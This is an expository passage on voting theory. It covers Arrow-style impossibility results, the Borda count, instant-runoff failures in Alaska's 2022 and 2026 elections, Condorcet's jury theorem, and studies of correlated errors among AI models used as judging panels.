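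With an even number of voters, ties can make the ranking inconsistent. If one person votes C-A-B and another B-C-A, A ties with B and B ties with C, yet both voters prefer C to A. The economist Hervé Moulin solved this by adding "phantom" voters, fixed ballots that the rule counts along with the real ones.

These benefits apply to majority comparisons but not to every voting rule. The five ballots in the Borda example are single-peaked on the line A, B, C, yet the manipulation still works. *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024) proves that the Borda count satisfies Arrow's independence only when the permitted rankings have a special cyclic structure. Maskin discusses the simplest case, in which everyone votes A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B. Each voter who prefers A to B then gives A exactly one point more than B, and each voter who prefers B to A gives B exactly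 two points more, so the gap depends only on which of the two the voter prefers. These rankings, which account for 18 of the 19 ballots, are also the ones that cause majority cycles, so a restriction that helps one rule may be the worst case for another.

The assumption that all voters arrange the candidates along the same line is a strong one. Voters who judge candidates on both taxation and immigration may have reasonable preferences that don't fit any single line, although there is some evidence that discussion can bring a group's preferences closer to fitting one.

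### Strength of preference

Arrow's framework uses only rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen extended it to let each person assign every option a number. He found that the impossibility remains unless those numbers can be compared between people.

Suppose Ann scores X at 10 and Y at 4, while Ben scores X at 2 and Y at 6. X leads by 12 to 10. If nothing fixes the size of Ben's units relative to Ann's, we could equally double his scores, and then Y leads by 16 to 14. A rule that has to give the same answer in both cases cannot choose between X and Y by comparing their totals.

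If the numbers are comparable, the group must still choose among several rules. Utilitarianism picks the option with the highest total, which is X on the original numbers. John Rawls's difference principle picks the option under which the worst-off person does best. That is Y, because the lower of the two numbers is 4 for Y and 2 for X.

It is also unclear where the numbers would come from. Maskin notes that we can check whether someone prefers X to Y by offering them the choice, but there is no such test of how much they prefer it. Economists can infer numbers from choices between lotteries, but those numbers partly reflect people's attitudes to risk. Scoring also gives voters more reason to misreport their preferences. With only two options, nobody has a reason to lie in a majority vote, but if scores from 0 to 10 are added up, Ann has a reason to give X 10 and Y 0 even if she only slightly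 prefers X.

Grades such as "good" and "poor" require less. If an odd number of voters grade every option and the group ranks the options by their median grades, the rule satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. It satisfies independence because it compares A and B using only the grades for A and B. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed this idea into majority judgment. Late in life, Arrow accepted that grading offers possibilities his framework had left out. However, the voters must mean roughly the same thing by "good". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, if their standards can differ widely, grades provide no more information than rankings, and a similar impossibility result applies.

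### Leaving the choice to chance

Gibbard's 1973 result does not apply to rules that use chance, which Gibbard (1977) examines in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. These rules turn rankings into a probability for each option. He calls such a rule unilateral if only one voter can affect the outcome, and duple if only two fixed options can win. He shows that any strategy-proof rule of this kind must be a random mixture of unilateral and duple rules.

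Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice is a mixture of unilateral rules. On the 19 ballots, A wins with a probability of about 32%, B 42% and C 26%. Nobody can gain by lying, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the voter does best by having ranked their true favourite first. Another strategy-proof rule draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Because of the cycle, each option then wins with probability one third.

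The second rule can elect an option that everybody likes less than some other, because the better one may not be drawn. If the group rules this out and there are at least three options, the only rules left draw a voter at random and elect that voter's first choice. Every voter then has a fair share of influence, but an option that 18 of 19 people rank last still has a one in 19 chance of winning if the other person ranks it first. Using only a small amount of chance does not help either, because Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms*, proved that a rule that satisfies a unanimity condition and does not leave "too much" to chance is either manipulable or dictatorial.

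### A weaker independence condition

Maskin relaxes the independence condition because he thinks it is stricter than it needs to be to prevent vote splitting. Under his version, the group must order X and Y the same way in two profiles if each voter's order of X and Y, and the number of other options that voter ranks between them, are the same in both. He still uses rankings, allows every profile and excludes chance.

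The number of options a voter ranks between X and Y may indicate how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. Maskin imagines an observer who knows a voter's ranking but has no prior information that distinguishes the options. He proves that the observer should expect a larger gap in utility between X and Y if the voter ranks Z between them than if Z is above or below both. The observer can't draw any other inference of this kind from the ranking without further assumptions.

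The modified condition still excludes plurality, because the Rubio supporters in his example rank nobody between Kasich and Trump on either version of their ballots. It excludes instant-runoff voting for much the same reason. If Rubio has 35% of first places and Kasich 25%, Kasich is eliminated and Trump wins. But if the Rubio supporters instead vote Kasich-Trump-Rubio, Kasich wins outright.

Maskin proved that only the Borda count meets the modified condition together with unrestricted domain, May's conditions of anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness (adapted to more than two options), and two further requirements. The first is that if separate groups of voters all arrive at the same ranking without ties, the top option in that ranking must also come first when the groups combine. The second is continuity, which means that the group's preference can't switch between two options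 without passing through a tie.

The proof assumes a continuum of voters, none of whom is indifferent between any two options. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) establishes a version for finitely many voters and more than three candidates. The result is more fragile with three candidates, where Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, finds rules that satisfy Maskin's independence condition but are far from the Borda count. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, arrive at the Borda count for finite electorates by also requiring that small changes in voters' preferences not affect the outcome too much.

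The Borda count is still not strategy-proof. The voter who changed A-B-C to A-C-B put C between A and B, which on Maskin's reading is a sign that the voter strongly prefers A to B. Voters can therefore easily fake the information that the modified condition allows a rule to use. Clones also distort this information, because if everyone ranks a clone of C just below C, the clone comes between C and B on many ballots even though nobody feels any differently about C and B.

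*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) weakens independence in another way. Roughly, its condition lets other options overturn one option's defeat of another only by making the group's majorities more cyclic. Together with five other axioms, this condition singles out Split Cycle, the rule that discards the smallest win in every cycle. Split Cycle and the Borda count both elect B on the 19 ballots. On the five ballots, A beats each rival by 3 to 2, so there is no cycle and Split Cycle elects A. The Borda count elects B instead, because the two voters who prefer B to A also rank C between B and A.

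## How instant-runoff elections have behaved

Arrow's theorem does not establish how often voting rules fail in practice, so researchers need full ballot records from real elections to find out. Many of the records they have come from instant-runoff voting. San Francisco adopted this rule in 2004, and McCune and Wilson describe it as the only ranked rule now used in American political elections. A single Alaskan election shows most of its known weaknesses.

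### Alaska, August 2022

On 16 August 2022 Alaska held a special election to fill its only seat in the US House of Representatives. It was the state's first statewide instant runoff. The candidates were Nick Begich and Sarah Palin, both Republicans, and Mary Peltola, a Democrat. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, rebuilt the ballot table from the state's records, leaving out write-in candidates:

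| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | Nobody second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |

It is not entirely clear how officials handled some unusual ballots, so most cells in Fox and Bruyns's table differ, but by no more than 112 votes.

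In Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House, no candidate won a majority of first-choice votes on the 188,582 ballots. Begich had the fewest and was eliminated, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 votes to 86,026.

Many of Palin's and Peltola's voters ranked Begich second, but the count never reached those second choices. He beats Peltola head-to-head by 87,859 to 79,451 when the 34,049 Palin voters who ranked him second are included. He beats Palin by 101,217 to 63,618 when the 47,407 Peltola voters who ranked him second are included. Begich was therefore the Condorcet winner, yet he was eliminated first. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting and Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, calls this pattern "Condorcet failure", in which a candidate whom most voters find acceptable is eliminated early for lack of first-choice votes, often leaving a final between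 two more polarising candidates. It is also commonly called the centre squeeze.

Palin was a spoiler, which Graham-Squire and McCune define as a losing candidate whose removal would change the winner. Without her, Begich would have beaten Peltola. Begich was eliminated before Palin lost in the last round, so her supporters' second-choice votes for him never counted. These voters did not get the protection that advocates of instant-runoff voting often promise when they assure people that they can safely rank their favourite first, because their second choice will count if the favourite loses. If 2,582 of the 34,049 voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had put Begich first, Palin would have been eliminated instead of him, and he would have won.

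Peltola could also have lost by gaining support. Suppose that 6,000 of the people who ranked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second. Palin would have had 52,973 first places, fewer than Begich, and been eliminated. Begich would then have beaten Peltola in the last round by 87,859 to 85,451. Peltola would have lost if any number of these voters from 5,164 to 8,407 had switched. With fewer, Begich would still have been eliminated before Palin, and with more, Peltola would have had enough votes to beat him.

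The no-show failure works in a similar way. If 6,000 of the voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had stayed home, Palin would again have dropped out first, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 81,859 to 79,451. By voting, they helped elect Peltola, their last choice.

Both examples are hypothetical, since nobody switched or stayed at home in this way. But Fox and Bruyns point out that the reverse may have happened without anyone knowing. If 6,000 people had planned to rank Peltola first and Palin second, but decided in the last week to vote for Palin alone, then Peltola won because she lost their support. The ballots record only people's final choices, so they cannot show whether this happened.

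On these ballots, plurality also elects Peltola, but every Condorcet rule elects Begich. So does the averaged Borda count, by about 212,000 points to Peltola's 187,000 (with 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second). Clelland also estimates the result under two rules that don't use rankings. Under approval voting, where people vote for as many candidates as they like, Begich would have needed rather more than a third of voters to approve their second choice too. Clelland thinks Peltola would probably still have won, because voters in St Louis, which uses approval voting in its primaries, approved only 1.1 or 1.2 candidates on average in three-candidate races. Under STAR voting, where people score the candidates and the two with the highest totals go to a runoff, Begich would almost certainly have won.

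### Exhausted ballots

About a fifth of Begich's supporters, 11,290 people, ranked nobody else, so their ballots were exhausted when he was eliminated. Peltola's 91,266 votes were 51.48% of the ballots still in the count but only 48.40% of those in the first round. Clelland uses this to correct the claim that instant-runoff voting guarantees a majority winner, and adds that no voting system can guarantee a majority of all votes cast when there are more than two candidates.

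The exhausted ballots probably didn't change the result. Begich voters who named a second choice preferred Palin to Peltola by 64% to 36%. If the other 11,290 had split the same way, Peltola would still have won by about 2,200 votes.

Ballots that ranked neither finalist may have mattered more in November 2026. Nick Begich, by then the incumbent in the same Alaska House seat, led on first choices with 47.5%. Bill Hill, an independent endorsed by the Democratic Party, had 41.8%. Eric Hafner, who ran as a Democrat from a prison in New York and had never lived in Alaska, had 7.9%. *Republican U.S. Rep. Begich wins reelection* (2026), a report by the Alaskan broadcaster KYUK, describes advertisements from Hill's side warning voters about a "fake Democrat". After the last elimination, Begich won by 140,346 to 132,961, a margin of 7,385. According to HeadTopics' *Republican Rep. Nick Begich Wins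 Second Term in Alaska U.S. House Race*, which reposts a local television report, 10,693 of Hafner's ballots went to Hill and 1,627 to Begich, while 11,465 ranked neither.

If those 11,465 ballots had split like the other Hafner ballots, Hill would have won by about 1,000 votes. That assumption is very uncertain, because someone who ranks only Hafner may dislike both finalists, have no view about them, or not know that a second choice could count, and the ballot looks the same in each case. Invalid rankings were rare. Hanson (2026), in *The Alaska Race That’s Closer Than the First-Choice Numbers Suggest*, ran the state's provisional file of 282,698 ballots through counting software before the official tabulation. In the first round of the House race, only 194 were void because the voter had given two candidates the same rank, and another 250 because of skipped rankings.

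### How often the rule fails

Graham-Squire and McCune set Alaska against the cases that researchers had documented by 2022, out of hundreds of American instant-runoff elections:

| Failure | Documented US cases, including Alaska |
|---|---|
| The Condorcet winner loses | 2 |
| A losing candidate is a spoiler | 3 |
| More support could make the winner lose | 3 |
| Some voters would have done better by not voting | 1 |

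The other case in the first row is the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. The Democrat was the Condorcet winner but was eliminated when three candidates remained. The Republican, who lost in the final round, was the spoiler. The third spoiler case is a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis.

These counts include only known cases, so they are minimums. Clelland notes that the official results in Alaska were not enough to identify the Condorcet winner, because they left out the second choices of Palin's and Peltola's voters. Identifying the winner required the full record of every ballot, so failures of this kind can go unnoticed where officials don't publish one.

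There is less evidence on majority cycles. In *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, more than 99% of the simulated elections have a Condorcet winner, but the simulation places voters and candidates on one line, where Black's theorem leads us to expect almost no cycles. The ballots from Alaska's August 2022 election contain no cycle, because Begich beats Peltola head-to-head and both beat Palin.

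Fox and Bruyns used ballots from 421 American elections held between 2004 and 2023 to study the effects of switching to the Borda count. They tested the untreated, modified and averaged counts, along with two versions that widen the gaps near the top of the ballot. With six candidates, the usual points run from 6 down to 1, while the "quadratic" version gives 16, 11, 7, 4, 2 and 1, and the "exponential" version gives 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The standard complaint against Borda is that a majority's first choice can lose, but this happened rarely or never, depending on the version. All five versions also avoid monotonicity failures. However, voters could more often have gained by leaving candidates off their ballots or by moving a compromise candidate up to first place. In most elections the choice of rule makes no difference. Fox and Bruyns cite earlier work in which even the two methods that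 agreed least, plurality and a version of the Borda count, picked the same winner about 76% of the time.

### Simulated and real electorates

McCune and Wilson, who invented the profile of 19 ballots, asked how often instant-runoff voting elects the weakest of three candidates. They studied only three-candidate elections because the risk falls sharply when there are more candidates. They used four definitions of "weakest": the lowest Borda score, the most last-place rankings, the lowest total utility, and last place under Bucklin voting, which adds second places to first places when no candidate has a majority. They calculated exact rates under standard random models of how voters rank candidates, and ran simulations in which voters and candidates have positions in one or two dimensions. They also examined real elections in Australia, Scotland and the United States.

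In most of the models, the instant-runoff winner has the lowest total utility in 5% of elections or fewer. In some of the spatial models the rate is more than 20%, which McCune and Wilson attribute to extreme polarisation. Such winners are uncommon in the real elections.

One reason for the difference may be that real preferences follow some pattern. Instant-runoff voting cannot elect the candidate with the most last places if everyone ranks all three candidates and the candidates can be placed on a line so that nobody ranks the middle one last. Unless there is a tie, one of the outer two is then last on more than half the ballots. That candidate would lose head-to-head against either of the others, and instant-runoff voting never elects such a candidate, known as a Condorcet loser. A could win the 19-ballot election with the most last places only because those ballots fit no such line.

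Failure rates also depend on what counts as a failure. McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, study elections whose ballots can be divided into two groups so that the same candidate wins in each group but loses overall. They find instant-runoff voting "highly susceptible" to this in three-candidate races. Their example is a 2022 race for the Alaska Senate, in which Cathy Giessel had 5,653 first-place votes, Roger Holland 5,535 and Roselynn Cacy 5,521. Giessel won the runoff against Holland by 7,883 to 5,953, but the ballots can be divided so that Holland wins both groups, or divided differently so that Cacy wins both.

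Holland doesn't seem to have been wronged. One of his two groups contains fewer than a tenth of the ballots, and he wins it by 737 to 735. Giessel beats each rival head-to-head, so she is also the Condorcet winner. Because of the paradox, polling stations can't simply report their local winners, or even their first-place totals. They have to send the number of ballots with each ranking to a central count.

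The evidence on moderate candidates shows how much simulated results can depend on assumptions about voters. *Candidate Moderation* re-examines work by Atkinson, Foley and Ganz, who used a large American survey to place 100,000 simulated voters per state on a left-right line based on how strongly respondents identified with a party. They drew four voters at random as candidates, had every voter rank all four by distance, and repeated this 100,000 times for each state. Condorcet winners were usually much closer to the median voter than instant-runoff winners, especially in polarised states. Atkinson and his colleagues concluded that reformers worried about polarisation should prefer a Condorcet rule.

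The 2026 study instead places voters by how liberal or conservative they call themselves, since a person on the far left may not be a strong Democrat, and it lets many voters rank only some of the candidates. With these two changes, the Condorcet winners become less moderate on average and lose most of their advantage over instant-runoff winners. The study doesn't claim that its voter distributions are accurate or present its results as a case for any one rule.

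Incomplete rankings may matter so much because a candidate in the middle wins one-to-one contests with second choices from both sides. In Alaska, Begich had only 53,810 first places, so he needed second choices from Palin's voters to beat Peltola and from Peltola's voters to beat Palin. About a third of each group ranked nobody else. If most of Palin's voters had done the same, Begich would have lost to Peltola one-to-one and there would have been no Condorcet failure, even if voters' opinions of the candidates had not changed.

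### Whether rarity is a defence

Graham-Squire and McCune call the Alaskan election an outlier that doesn't necessarily invalidate instant-runoff voting. It was close, two Republicans split their party's vote in a state that usually elects one, and Palin was unusually famous and divisive. They add that a different winner would also have drawn protests. If Begich, the Condorcet winner, had been elected, Peltola's supporters could have objected that she had 22,000 more first-place votes than he did.

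Instant-runoff is easier to defend when compared with plurality. Fox and Bruyns list three failures that both rules share: a Condorcet winner can lose, a spoiler can change the result, and voters may have to abandon a favourite to stop someone worse. Plurality can also elect a Condorcet loser. Most of these failures can't be seen from plurality ballots, which record only first choices. Alaska's problem was discovered because voters had ranked the candidates. However, plurality is monotonic, and under it people never get a worse result by voting than by staying home.

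Critics can reply that the average failure rate, though low, is the wrong measure because it includes elections in which a majority of voters rank the same candidate first. Plurality, instant-runoff voting and every Condorcet rule all elect that candidate, so these elections don't test the rule. Graham-Squire and McCune acknowledge that monotonicity failures are much more likely in close contests, and the weak winners in McCune and Wilson's simulations appear mainly in very polarised electorates. Reformers often recommend instant-runoff voting for these conditions. Critics would want a failure rate among close three-way races, but the handful of documented cases is too few to estimate one with any confidence.

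### Alaska in November 2026

On 3 November 2026 Alaskans rejected Ballot Measure 2, which would have repealed instant-runoff voting in the state. Associated Press (2026) reported that this was the second time in two years that voters had rejected repeal. The 2024 attempt failed by 743 votes, according to KYUK's *Early results show Alaskans rejecting repeal of ranked choice voting*. The 2026 margin was about 54% to 46%, as Huang (2026) reports in *Results in Alaska’s 2026 ranked choice voting elections* for FairVote, a group that campaigns for ranked ballots. The vote reflected opinion on more than instant runoffs, because the measure would also have ended some rules on disclosing campaign donors and the open primary, which sends the top four candidates to the general election regardless of party. By late October the measure's opponents had raised $10.4 million and its main backers nearly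 $2.6 million.

The US Senate election on the same day looked like a natural experiment on near-identical options. Senator Dan Sullivan faced Peltola and a retired teacher also named Dan Sullivan. Officials tried to disqualify the teacher, but the courts reinstated him. IBTimes UK's *How Did Alaska End up With Two Dan Sullivans* (2026) reports that the ballot listed the senator as "Sullivan, Dan S.", a Republican and the incumbent, and the teacher as "Sullivan, Daniel J. Jr.", with no party. Republicans alleged that Democrats had recruited the teacher to confuse voters. Peltola denied knowing of any scheme, and investigations were still open when the state certified the result.

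Oberstaedt (2026), also writing for FairVote, argued before the election in *Dan Sullivan faces Dan Sullivan for Alaska Senate seat* that ranked ballots reduce this danger because people can rank both men. In theory, that is right for clones, meaning candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other. But two candidates with the same name are not clones if voters tell them apart and like only one. And a voter who confuses them, marks the wrong one and ranks nobody else gets no protection, because the ballot is exhausted when that candidate is eliminated.

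The election didn't test any of this, because Peltola won a majority of first choices by about 400 votes and officials transferred no ballots. Gooding (2026), in *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*, gives her 144,486 first choices, or 50.14%, against 131,965 for the senator and 4,765 for his namesake. Even with all of his namesake's votes, the senator would have finished more than 7,700 behind. The House race on the same ballot is more informative, because Hafner shared a party label with Hill's backers and officials did transfer his ballots. Fewer than half went to Hill.

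## When a majority of jurors is likely to be right

A jury's verdict can be wrong, and Condorcet asked how often a majority of jurors gets it right. The same question is harder to ask of an election such as Alaska's in 2022, where another counting rule would have elected someone else but nobody can show that the wrong person won.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose that one of two verdicts is correct and that an odd number of jurors, n, decide by majority. Each juror has the same competence p, which is the probability that a juror voting alone gives the correct answer. The jurors' errors are also independent, so one juror's mistake makes no other juror more likely to be mistaken. The probability that the majority is right is then

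P = Σ C(n, m) × p^m × (1 − p)^(n − m), added up over every m from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to pick m jurors out of n. With three jurors of competence 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time.

Condorcet's theorem applies to jurors who vote independently, each with probability p of being right. If p is above one half, the probability P that the majority is right rises as the jury grows through the odd numbers, and approaches 1. If p is below one half, P falls towards 0.

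| Competence | 1 juror | 3 jurors | 11 jurors | 101 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 57% | 63% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Larger juries are more likely to be right when each juror's competence, p, is above one half. If two jurors join a jury of three, and all five have competence 0.6, the newcomers can change the result only when the original three split 2–1 and both newcomers side with the minority. The original jury has a correct 2–1 majority with probability 0.432, and both newcomers are wrong with probability 0.16, so they overturn a correct result with probability of about 0.069. It has a wrong 2–1 majority with probability 0.288, and both newcomers are right with probability 0.36, so they correct a wrong result with probability of about 0.104. Adding them therefore raises the jury's chance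 of being right from 64.8% to 68.3%. At any size, the second probability is p/(1 − p) times the first, so it is larger whenever p is above one half. In a very large jury, the share of correct votes is almost certain to be close to p, and is therefore almost certain to be a majority if p is above one half.

A juror's competence may depend on which verdict is correct. If 80% of defendants are guilty, a juror who always votes "guilty" is right 80% of the time, but a jury of such people convicts every innocent defendant. The most common modern version of the theorem therefore requires jurors to be right more often than not both when the defendant is guilty and when he is innocent (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

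The wording of the question matters too. In the encyclopedia's example, a climate panel votes on whether temperatures will rise by 2.3 degrees. Even good forecasters may usually reject this claim when it is true, because the evidence fits nearby figures just as well. The theorem also assumes that jurors vote for the verdict they believe, which is not always rational.

### Unequal competence

Adding less competent members to a jury can make its majority less likely to be right. A juror with competence 0.9 is right 90% of the time on her own, but if two jurors with competence 0.6 join her, the majority is right only 79% of the time. A jury made up only of jurors with competence 0.6 would need about forty members to be right as often as she is.

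A better rule gives the expert's vote more weight. If both verdicts seemed equally likely beforehand, a juror with competence p who votes for a verdict multiplies its odds by p/(1 − p). This factor is 9 for the expert and 1.5 for each of the others. The factors from independent votes multiply, so their logarithms add, and the best weight for each vote is log(p/(1 − p)). Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved that no rule is more accurate when jurors are independent and their competence is known. The expert's vote has about 5.4 times the weight of an ordinary one, so five of the others cannot outvote her but six can. A juror with competence 0.5 gets zero weight, and a vote from anyone below that counts as evidence for the opposite verdict.

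To use such weights, a court would need a record of how often each juror had been right before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge political questions better than others. But he argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people left out could rightly object to being ruled by those chosen. Random selection avoids part of the problem, because if a court draws every jury afresh from the whole population, larger juries don't tend to contain worse jurors, and increasing the jury's size helps again.

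### Rankings as estimates of a true order

Condorcet applied the same reasoning to ranked ballots. In his error model, a voter orders each pair of options correctly with probability p. In 1988 the economist Peyton Young showed that Kemeny's rule, a method of counting ranked ballots, always picks the most likely true order under this model, so the rule can also be used to combine jurors' judgements about which order is correct.

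If s of the 57 comparisons on the 19 ballots agree with a proposed order, the probability of getting these ballots if that order is true is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(57 − s). (The three comparisons on one ballot are not fully independent, because they have to form a ranking, but the correction is the same for every proposed order and cancels out when orders are compared.) When p is above one half, this probability rises with s, so the ballots are most probable under the order that agrees with the most comparisons. B-C-A agrees with six more comparisons than the runner-up, A-B-C, so if p is 0.6, the ballots are 1.5^6, or about 11, times as probable under B-C-A as under A-B-C. If all six orders also seemed equally likely before the vote, the probability after it is about 82% that B-C-A is the true order and about 87% that B is the best option.

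The most likely order does not always begin with the option most likely to be best. Suppose again that ten people vote A-B-C and nine vote B-C-A. Kemeny's rule picks A-B-C, which agrees with 39 of the voters' pairwise comparisons, but B-A-C agrees with 38 and B-C-A with 37. At a competence of 0.6, the orders that put B first have a combined probability of 53%, and those that put A first have 47%. Above a competence of about 0.62, A is more likely to be best. Young found that when voters are barely better than chance, the option most likely to be best is the Borda winner, which here is B. Whether Borda's or Condorcet's approach is right may therefore depend on how reliable the voters are and whether they want the whole order or only the best option.

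### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

Real jurors all sit through the same trial. A secret ballot stops them from copying each other's votes, but it does not make their errors independent, because a lying witness who has fooled one juror has probably fooled others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists influences that jurors may have in common, including witness reports, concepts, and noise or heat in the room.

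Suppose that in four trials out of five the evidence points the right way, and each juror is right with probability 2/3. In the other one the evidence is misleading, and each juror is right with probability 1/3. Average competence is still 0.6, and jurors still err independently within any one trial. A majority of 11 is now right 73% of the time, slightly less than before, but a majority of 101 is right only 80% of the time instead of 98%. No larger jury can do better than 80%, because adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely in the misleading trials.

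The theorem's two conditions are therefore hard to meet together. Within a single trial, with everything the jurors share held fixed, their errors may well be independent, but in some trials their competence is below one half. Averaged over trials, their competence is above one half, but their errors are no longer independent.

Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, proved a more modest theorem for this situation. It requires only that competence exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger juries then remain more reliable than smaller ones, but as juries grow, their reliability approaches the share of cases in which the evidence is not misleading (counting half of any cases in which it points neither way). In the example, that share is 80%.

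We can also express the loss as a smaller jury. Take the correlation between the errors of each pair of jurors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two always err together, and average it over all pairs. For k jurors,

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation).

The formula comes from survey sampling, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it to find how many independent answers would give an average as precise as k correlated answers do. In the example with misleading trials, the correlation is only 0.074, but 101 jurors are equivalent to about 12 independent ones, and no number of jurors is equivalent to more than 13.5. With 13 independent jurors, the majority would be right about 77% of the time, and with 15, about 79%, close to the ceiling of 80%. The match isn't exact because the formula measures how much the share of correct votes varies, and two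 juries with the same effective number can differ in how often their majorities are right.

### AI models as jurors

Developers often use language models to judge the answers of other models, and some combine several judges in a panel, hoping that their errors will cancel out. The preprint *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers. In the main experiment, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their majority label counted as the correct answer.

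The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models, however many, would raise this to only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent models with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%, even after a rough allowance for some items being harder than others. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

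Comparing the panel with the best model is a demanding test, because using that model requires knowing in advance which one it is. The nine models averaged 67.5%, so picking one at random would, on average, have given worse results than the panel. But on two other sets of sentences, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The correlation was also high when the models chose the better of two responses, a task like the one annotators do for RLHF. On that task, the panel had about two effective votes and was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best model.

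The obvious remedies did little. Weighting votes by accuracy raised the main result to 72.2%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different developers, and keeping only the best model from each developer reduced the effective number to 1.93.

Kohli estimates the effective number for people at 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the set of sentences. The estimate comes from drawing ten labels per item from the pool of 100 and treating the annotators as interchangeable, not from actual juries. The scoring also favours people, because if most annotators made the same mistake, their answer would count as correct and a model that avoided the mistake would count as wrong. The experiment is good evidence that the models tend to disagree with the human majority on the same items, but much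 weaker evidence that people share fewer mistakes than models do.

Small models show a similar pattern. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well models with at most 14 billion parameters could check answers to mathematical, scientific and general questions against reference solutions. The best model was right 89.55% of the time, and forming juries of three from the top five models added only 0.06%. Three judges who were each right 89% of the time and made errors independently would have reached about 97% by majority vote.

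Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model such correlations by treating each model's judgement as a combination of a part shared by all the models and an individual part. The latent correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation that comes from the shared part. In a very large panel, the individual parts cancel out, so the majority is wrong whenever the shared part is bad enough. If each model is right with probability p, the majority's error rate approaches Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The latent correlation between openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6. At that correlation, if each model is right 80% of the time, an infinitely large panel has an error rate of about 14%, compared with 20% for one model.

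This 0.6 is a latent correlation, whereas Kohli's 0.391 is a correlation between the errors themselves. If competence is near one half, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.41, so the two studies roughly agree. Asking one model the same question several times helps even less than asking different models. The median latent correlation of a model with itself was 1.00, and taking the majority of three answers barely reduced losses.

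Replacing majority voting with a better rule would not remove the limit. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that when all pairs of models are equally correlated, the same error rate remains even with the best possible way of combining their votes. They also show that the most accurate models form the best panel if errors are independent, but not necessarily if errors are correlated, because a weaker model that fails on different questions can add more. They propose building a panel one model at a time, each time choosing the model that adds the most new information about the correct answer, and report that on three sets of questions this beats choosing models by accuracy. Kohli's results suggest that measuring errors in this way is safer than relying on a mix of developers.

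A panel can also require more or fewer votes than a majority. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers that might repeat common misconceptions. They used half the items to estimate each model's error rates and the correlations between models. They then used these estimates to set the number of approvals each committee required, given how harmful a wrong approval was compared with a wrong rejection. On the other half of the items, these thresholds reduced losses by 15.73% compared with majority voting. About four fifths of the improvement came from weighing the two kinds of error by their harm, which could have been done even while assuming the models were independent. The rest came from measuring the correlations.

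Shared mistakes also weaken the protection of a unanimity requirement. If each of five models wrongly approves a faulty program with probability 0.25, all five approve it about one time in a thousand when their errors are independent, but one time in four when they always err together.

Independent advisers can often disagree even when their majority is almost always right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often such advisers split with at least two on each side. With 20 advisers of competence 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet such a split occurs 61% of the time. If competence is below 0.8, a large enough panel is more likely to be split than to have a correct majority. A close vote is still weaker evidence than a lopsided one. With 14 advisers of competence 0.7, the majority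 is right 93.8% of the time overall, but 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. A panel may split less often than independence predicts because its questions were easy. If easy questions and unequal accuracy cannot explain the agreement, Sasahara and colleagues regard it as evidence that the advisers' errors are correlated.

### Whether the theorem applies to values

All these results assume that one of the alternatives is objectively correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann's chapter *Jury Theorems* (separate from their encyclopedia entry of the same title) calls this the main metaphysical assumption of such theorems. It is easy to accept when a jury decides whether someone committed a crime, but much more controversial when a parliament decides whether the law should permit euthanasia.

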